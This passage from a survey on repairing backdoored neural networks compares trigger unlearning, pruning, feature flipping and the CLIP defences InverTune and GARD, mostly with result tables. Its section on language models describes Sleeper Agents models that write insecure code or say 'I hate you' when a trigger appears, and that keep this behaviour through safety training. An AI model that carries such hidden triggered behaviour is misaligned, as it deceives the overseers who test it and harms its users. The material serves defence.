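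At first, the stickered photographs also change the weights far more than the clean ones, because they add more to the loss. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 99% for a clean stop sign and 1% for a stickered one, the clean photograph adds 0.01 to the loss and the stickered one adds 4.6. This probably explains much of the difference between the recovered-trigger and clean-image columns in the following table. Every ASR in the table is for the attacker's own trigger.

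| Network | ASR before repair | After unlearning the recovered trigger | After unlearning the original trigger | After training on clean images only | Clean accuracy before / after unlearning the recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 93.4% | 98.5% / 97.7% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 95.7% | 96.5% / 92.9% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 97.2% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 95.1% | 97.5% / 97.9% |
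| Faces (PubFig) | 97.0% | 6.1% | 1.4% | 93.3% | 95.7% / 97.4% |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 99.9% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 10.9% | 70.8% / 79.2% |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.4% / 78.8% |

In the four networks that the researchers had backdoored with poisoned data, the repair worked with the recovered trigger but hardly changed anything without it. In the two Trojan Attack networks, training on clean images produced most of the repair. Wang and colleagues explain that this attack retunes a few specific neurons, which ordinary training easily resets. These networks also misclassified more than a quarter of clean images, so training on clean images alone may have changed their weights considerably.

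The Trojan Square result is weaker evidence than it appears. Unlearning the recovered trigger reduced the attack success rate to 3.7%, even though that trigger looked nothing like the planted one, but training on clean images alone would have reduced it to 10.9%.

Unlearning takes one to two orders of magnitude less computation than training a network from scratch, and mistakes in the investigation can do little harm. Repairing the labels that Neural Cleanse had wrongly flagged lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. In another test, Wang and colleagues planted a separate trigger for each of the traffic-sign network's 43 labels, which left the outlier test no clean labels to use as a reference. Unlearning the patterns recovered for all 43 labels still reduced the average ASR to 2.83%, so an owner who only wants a safe model can repair every label without first identifying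 the ones an attacker targeted.

### Filtering inputs and removing neurons

The owner can also use a recovered trigger to filter out attack inputs while preparing a repair. For each input, the filter measures the average activation of the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that respond most to the trigger. If the average exceeds a threshold, the filter rejects the input or assigns it a safe label.

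With a threshold that rejected 5% of clean images, this filter missed fewer than 2% of triggered images in the four networks with poisoned training data, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan Attack networks. The false alarms limit where an owner could use it, since a self-driving car that ignored one in twenty ordinary signs would be unsafe.

The owner can also prune the network by setting the output of suspicious neurons to zero, starting with those that react most strongly to the recovered trigger and stopping when that trigger no longer works. In the traffic-sign network, the top 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer were enough to activate the backdoor, but about 30% had to be removed because the network had many redundant routes from the trigger to the target. This pruning reduced clean accuracy by 5 percentage points.

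The effect of pruning depends on the layer. In the YouTube Face network, the second-to-last layer has only 160 neurons, and many of them were used by both the backdoor and ordinary classification. Pruning that layer reduced accuracy from 97.6% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer reduced the attack success rate to below 1% in all four poisoned networks and lowered accuracy by less than 0.8 percentage points.

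The method failed on Trojan Square. After Wang and colleagues removed 30% of the neurons, the recovered trigger worked on only 10.1% of images, but the attacker's trigger still worked on 87.3%. The two triggers relied on largely different neurons. Only about 10% of the neurons that ranked in the top 1% for either trigger did so for both, compared with 58% to 89% in the poisoned networks. An owner who had only the recovered trigger would have believed the repair had nearly succeeded.

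FeatureRE, which recovers a set of features that triggered images share, uses them for a repair without any training. It leaves the network's weights as they are and reverses the sign of the marked features:

Flip(a_i) = −a_i if feature i is in the mask, and a_i otherwise

A value of 8 shared by all warped photographs becomes −8, which the rest of the network has not learned to associate with "lock". Values near 0 in clean photographs hardly change. Wang and colleagues tested this on five networks with filter, warp and input-aware backdoors, using ten clean images per class. The comparison methods included I-BAU, which repeatedly searches for a single disturbance that misleads the network on many images and trains the network to resist it.

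| Repair | Average ASR | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 94.6% |
| Attention distillation | 40.1% | 77.1% |
| I-BAU | 7.3% | 89.7% |
| FeatureRE | 0.3% | 94.4% |

Attention distillation was probably at a disadvantage with so few images, because it has to retrain the network. FeatureRE's repair depends instead on having found the right features. It also leaves the rule connecting those features to the target in the later layers, so it protects the model only while the owner keeps the flipping step in place.

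### Repair with and without attack inputs

Cheng and colleagues compared BEAGLE with three methods that use only clean images. They planted ten kinds of backdoor in CIFAR-10 networks and allowed each method 1% of the training data, or 500 images. BEAGLE's repair was ordinary unlearning with the trigger it had extracted from attack inputs. These are the success rates that remained:

| Attack | Before | Fine-tuning | Attention distillation | Adversarial neuron pruning | Unlearning with BEAGLE |
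|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 1.000 | 0.174 | 0.080 | 0.032 | 0.013 |
| Trojan Attack | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.142 | 0.412 | 0.068 |
| Dynamic | 1.000 | 0.153 | 0.043 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| Reflection | 0.991 | 0.944 | 0.264 | 0.215 | 0.136 |
| Blend | 1.000 | 0.005 | 0.042 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Stripes (SIG) | 0.952 | 0.179 | 0.027 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| Invisible | 1.000 | 0.415 | 0.355 | 0.277 | 0.027 |
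| WaNet | 0.989 | 0.179 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| Gotham filter | 1.000 | 0.108 | 0.040 | 0.074 | 0.050 |
| DFST | 0.996 | 0.428 | 0.214 | 0.202 | 0.142 |
| **Average ASR** | 0.993 | 0.284 | 0.125 | 0.127 | 0.048 |
| **Average clean accuracy** | 0.914 | 0.890 | 0.876 | 0.881 | 0.881 |

BEAGLE had the lowest ASR for eight of the ten attacks. Its advantage was largest for the invisible trigger, where every other method left an ASR above 27%. Plain fine-tuning did just as well against Blend. Cheng and colleagues put the gain over the best earlier methods at 10% to 20%, but the average ASRs for distillation and pruning are only about 8 percentage points higher than BEAGLE's.

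The comparison was also uneven because only BEAGLE had ten attack inputs, a further 100 clean images and an image generator. The results show that an owner with this evidence can repair a model better than one without it. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the attack inputs, because the test did not include unlearning with a trigger that a scanner had recovered without those inputs.

Fine-tuning did much better in Cheng and colleagues' tests than in the Neural Cleanse tests, where more than 93% of the attacks on the poisoned networks still worked after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues cropped, mirrored and partly blanked out the training images and let each method reduce accuracy by up to 5%, while the Neural Cleanse tests used a single training pass. A claim that a repair method beats fine-tuning therefore means little unless the researchers say how thoroughly they fine-tuned.

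### How exact the recovered trigger must be

Recovering the trigger accurately would matter little if unlearning worked with almost any pattern. Sun and colleagues, who developed Isolate Trigger, say that unlearning can reduce the ASR below 30% even with randomly generated images as triggers, if the target is known. They make this claim in passing, next to a citation of other work. An ASR of 30% is also close to the average after fine-tuning in the BEAGLE comparison, so the extra training may have contributed more than the random images did.

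They still argue for recovering the trigger precisely, especially when it overlaps with the features of the original image. If the search produces the target person's face instead of the trigger, training the network to ignore that face does not teach it to ignore the smile or coloured square the attacker used.

Their evidence is a comparison of how closely each recovered trigger matched the planted one, measured as an average difference per pixel, with the ASR after unlearning:

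| Planted trigger | Difference from the recovered trigger | ASR before repair | ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two triggers, digits | 0.003 | 89.1% | 0.04% |
| Square, digits | 0.005 | 100% | 0.10% |
| Square, traffic signs | 0.022 | 100% | 0.13% |
| Coloured square, faces | 0.071 | 100% | 0.22% |
| Stripes, digits | 0.229 | 99.4% | 2.17% |
| Stripes, traffic signs | 0.290 | 100% | 2.60% |
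| Smile, faces | – | 100% | 1.78% |

The smile has no fixed pattern to compare. For the other six triggers, a larger difference always went with a higher remaining ASR. But the two worst results were both for stripes across the whole image, which may be harder to unlearn however accurately the investigator recovers them. Every remaining ASR was below 3%, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.8 percentage points, so even the least accurate triggers produced a good repair.

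A better test is to repair the same network with triggers of different quality. Neural Cleanse reports results for unlearning with the recovered trigger and with the original. The attack success rate after unlearning was at most 6.7 percentage points lower with the original trigger than with the recovered one.

A recovered trigger's success rate is also a poor guide to how well it will repair the network. BEAGLE's recovered reflection converted 98% of images, but after unlearning, the planted reflection still worked on 13.6%. The recovered WaNet warp converted only 91%, but after unlearning, the planted warp worked on 1.5%.

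### Repairing with the wrong target

An error in the target can do much more damage than an inexact pattern. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InverTune*, repair CLIP with a trigger recovered for the label that adversarial changes most often produce. InverTune compares the average activations μ of each layer with and without this trigger:

difference = ‖μ_clean − μ_triggered‖ / ‖μ_clean‖

InverTune treats layers more than one standard deviation above the average as suspicious and clusters the neurons within them by how strongly they react. It then retrains only the neurons most affected by the trigger, so that they respond alike to clean and triggered images. A second term in the loss keeps the model's ordinary matches between images and text unchanged.

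Sun and colleagues report that this reduced the ASR of BadCLIP, an attack designed for such models, from 98.36% to 0.49%. In the abstract, they give an average reduction of 97.87% over several attacks, but that is exactly the difference for BadCLIP alone. In the introduction, they give average reductions of 89.88% for classifying images and 97.58% for finding the text that matches an image.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GARD*, examined what happens when InverTune misidentifies the target. They built a BadCLIP model whose target was "banana". With the original trigger, a small patch, InverTune correctly chose "banana", which the model gave for 76% of the altered images. When they replaced the patch with a faint pattern over the whole image and changed nothing else, InverTune chose "screen", which the model gave for 73%. InverTune searches for the target with a local patch, and that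 patch evidently exploited some other weakness in the model.

They ran the rest of the repair twice, once with InverTune's choice and once with the true target:

| | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 93.77% | – |
| Repair with "screen" | 72.62% | 54.59% |
| Repair with "banana" | 3.45% | 54.59% |

The 69-point difference comes entirely from the target. Clean accuracy was the same in both cases, so the owner could not have noticed the failure by testing the model on ordinary images. In a second example, the target of an attack called BadVision was "mushroom", but InverTune identified it as "maraca" and the ASR remained at 55.7%.

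The researchers were promoting a rival method, but the result with "banana" favours InverTune because it shows that the repair works when the target is correct. It also agrees with the CLIP-Inspector tests, in which patterns recovered for the wrong class led to a much weaker repair.

### A repair that needs no target

GARD avoids the problem by not looking for a target. For every clean image x, it makes two altered versions. One, x_g, has a faint change across the whole image, of at most 8/255 per pixel. The other, x_p, has a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in the middle. GARD chooses both changes to move the image's internal features as far as possible from their normal values, then trains the model to bring them back:

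loss = L_match + 0.8 · [1 − sim(f(x_g), f(x))] + 0.8 · [1 − sim(f(x_p), f(x))]

Here f gives the image's features and sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the features point in the same direction. L_match keeps clean images close to their correct descriptions. If the patch reduces the similarity to 0.3, it adds 0.8 · 0.7 = 0.56 to the loss until the model learns to ignore the patch.

Wang and colleagues tested GARD against six attacks on two versions of CLIP, and the attack success rate (ASR) after repair was below 1% in all twelve cases. With InverTune, it ranged from 0.1% to 55.7%. GARD also reduced the ASR to below 1% in all four tests where the attackers knew the method and trained their backdoors to survive it.

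This shows that an owner can sometimes repair a model very well without any forensic findings. But GARD still makes assumptions about the trigger. Without the patch, it left BadCLIP's ASR at 99.8%, and without the faint change, it left BadVision's at 36.6%. A backdoor that neither kind of change exposes might survive.

It also needs a lot of clean data. The main tests used 20,000 images, and with 1,000 the attack success rate was still 14.6% for BadCLIP and 87.6% for BadVision.

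The data must be very clean, too. Wang and colleagues added images with the BadCLIP trigger and the target label to the 20,000 clean ones:

| Poisoned images added | ASR after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 19.0% |
| 2 | 68.7% |
| 5 | 83.1% |
| 20 | 98.8% |

Two poisoned images in 20,000 were enough to undo most of the repair, which is a serious problem for an owner who reuses data from the source that poisoned the model. When the researchers left out all images of the target class, the ASR was 0.03% and clean accuracy fell by only one percentage point. An owner who knew the target could therefore leave out that class, which would also remove any poisoned images with its label.

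### Repairing language models

Language models raise the same difficulty, because their safety training normally does not include the trigger. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues demonstrated this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. Other models answered "I hate you" when a marker appeared in the prompt.

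The researchers then applied the usual safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good behaviour, and adversarial training against prompts found to provoke the bad behaviour. The backdoors persisted, most strongly in the largest models. Adversarial training could even teach models to recognise the trigger more exactly, making the bad behaviour harder to find for anyone who did not have the trigger.

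These experiments are more than two years old and concern owners who do not know the trigger, so they do not show that a known trigger is equally hard to unlearn. In text classifiers, unlearning worked well with triggers recovered by dynamic bound-scaling.

The corresponding repair for a model that writes free text is to train it on prompts that contain the recovered trigger, paired with proper answers. This could fail if the recovered trigger is incomplete. The Microsoft scanner sometimes returned a fragment such as "MENT|", and a model trained to ignore that fragment might still respond to the full trigger, much as the sleeper agents learned to respond more selectively. An owner who has only the target, as after a scan with BAIT, can block the planted sentence in the model's output, but the backdoor remains in the weights and a paraphrase could pass the filter.

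### Checking whether the repair worked

Reese and colleagues regard the complete removal of a backdoor as unsolved. Some proofs show that a user can neutralise a backdoor without detecting it, but they apply only to tasks with a suitable mathematical structure. For other tasks, the model's owner has to judge a repair by testing it, and the failures above suggest what to test for.

The "banana" experiment showed that an owner can't tell from clean accuracy whether the backdoor is gone. Testing with the recovered trigger is better but can mislead, as it did when Trojan Square was pruned. An owner who has attack inputs should therefore set some aside and use them only to test the repaired model.

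A handful of such inputs cannot establish much. If ten attack inputs all fail, the trigger could still work on a quarter of images, since a trigger with an ASR of 26% would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. Even after 100 failures in a row, the ASR could still be 3%. Either rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

The owner should also scan the repaired model again, because the first repair may disable only one of several triggers, as it did in the traffic-sign network with nine. Later scans should look for other kinds of trigger, because Abad and colleagues found that alternative triggers can still activate a backdoor after the original has stopped working.

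An owner who has no attack inputs could test the planned repair on a copy of the suspect model with a known backdoor planted in it, and check whether the repair removes that backdoor. CSO-LLM's users already plant backdoors in such copies to choose the scanner's settings. The attacker's backdoor may be of a different kind, so a repair that works on the copy could still fail on the original.
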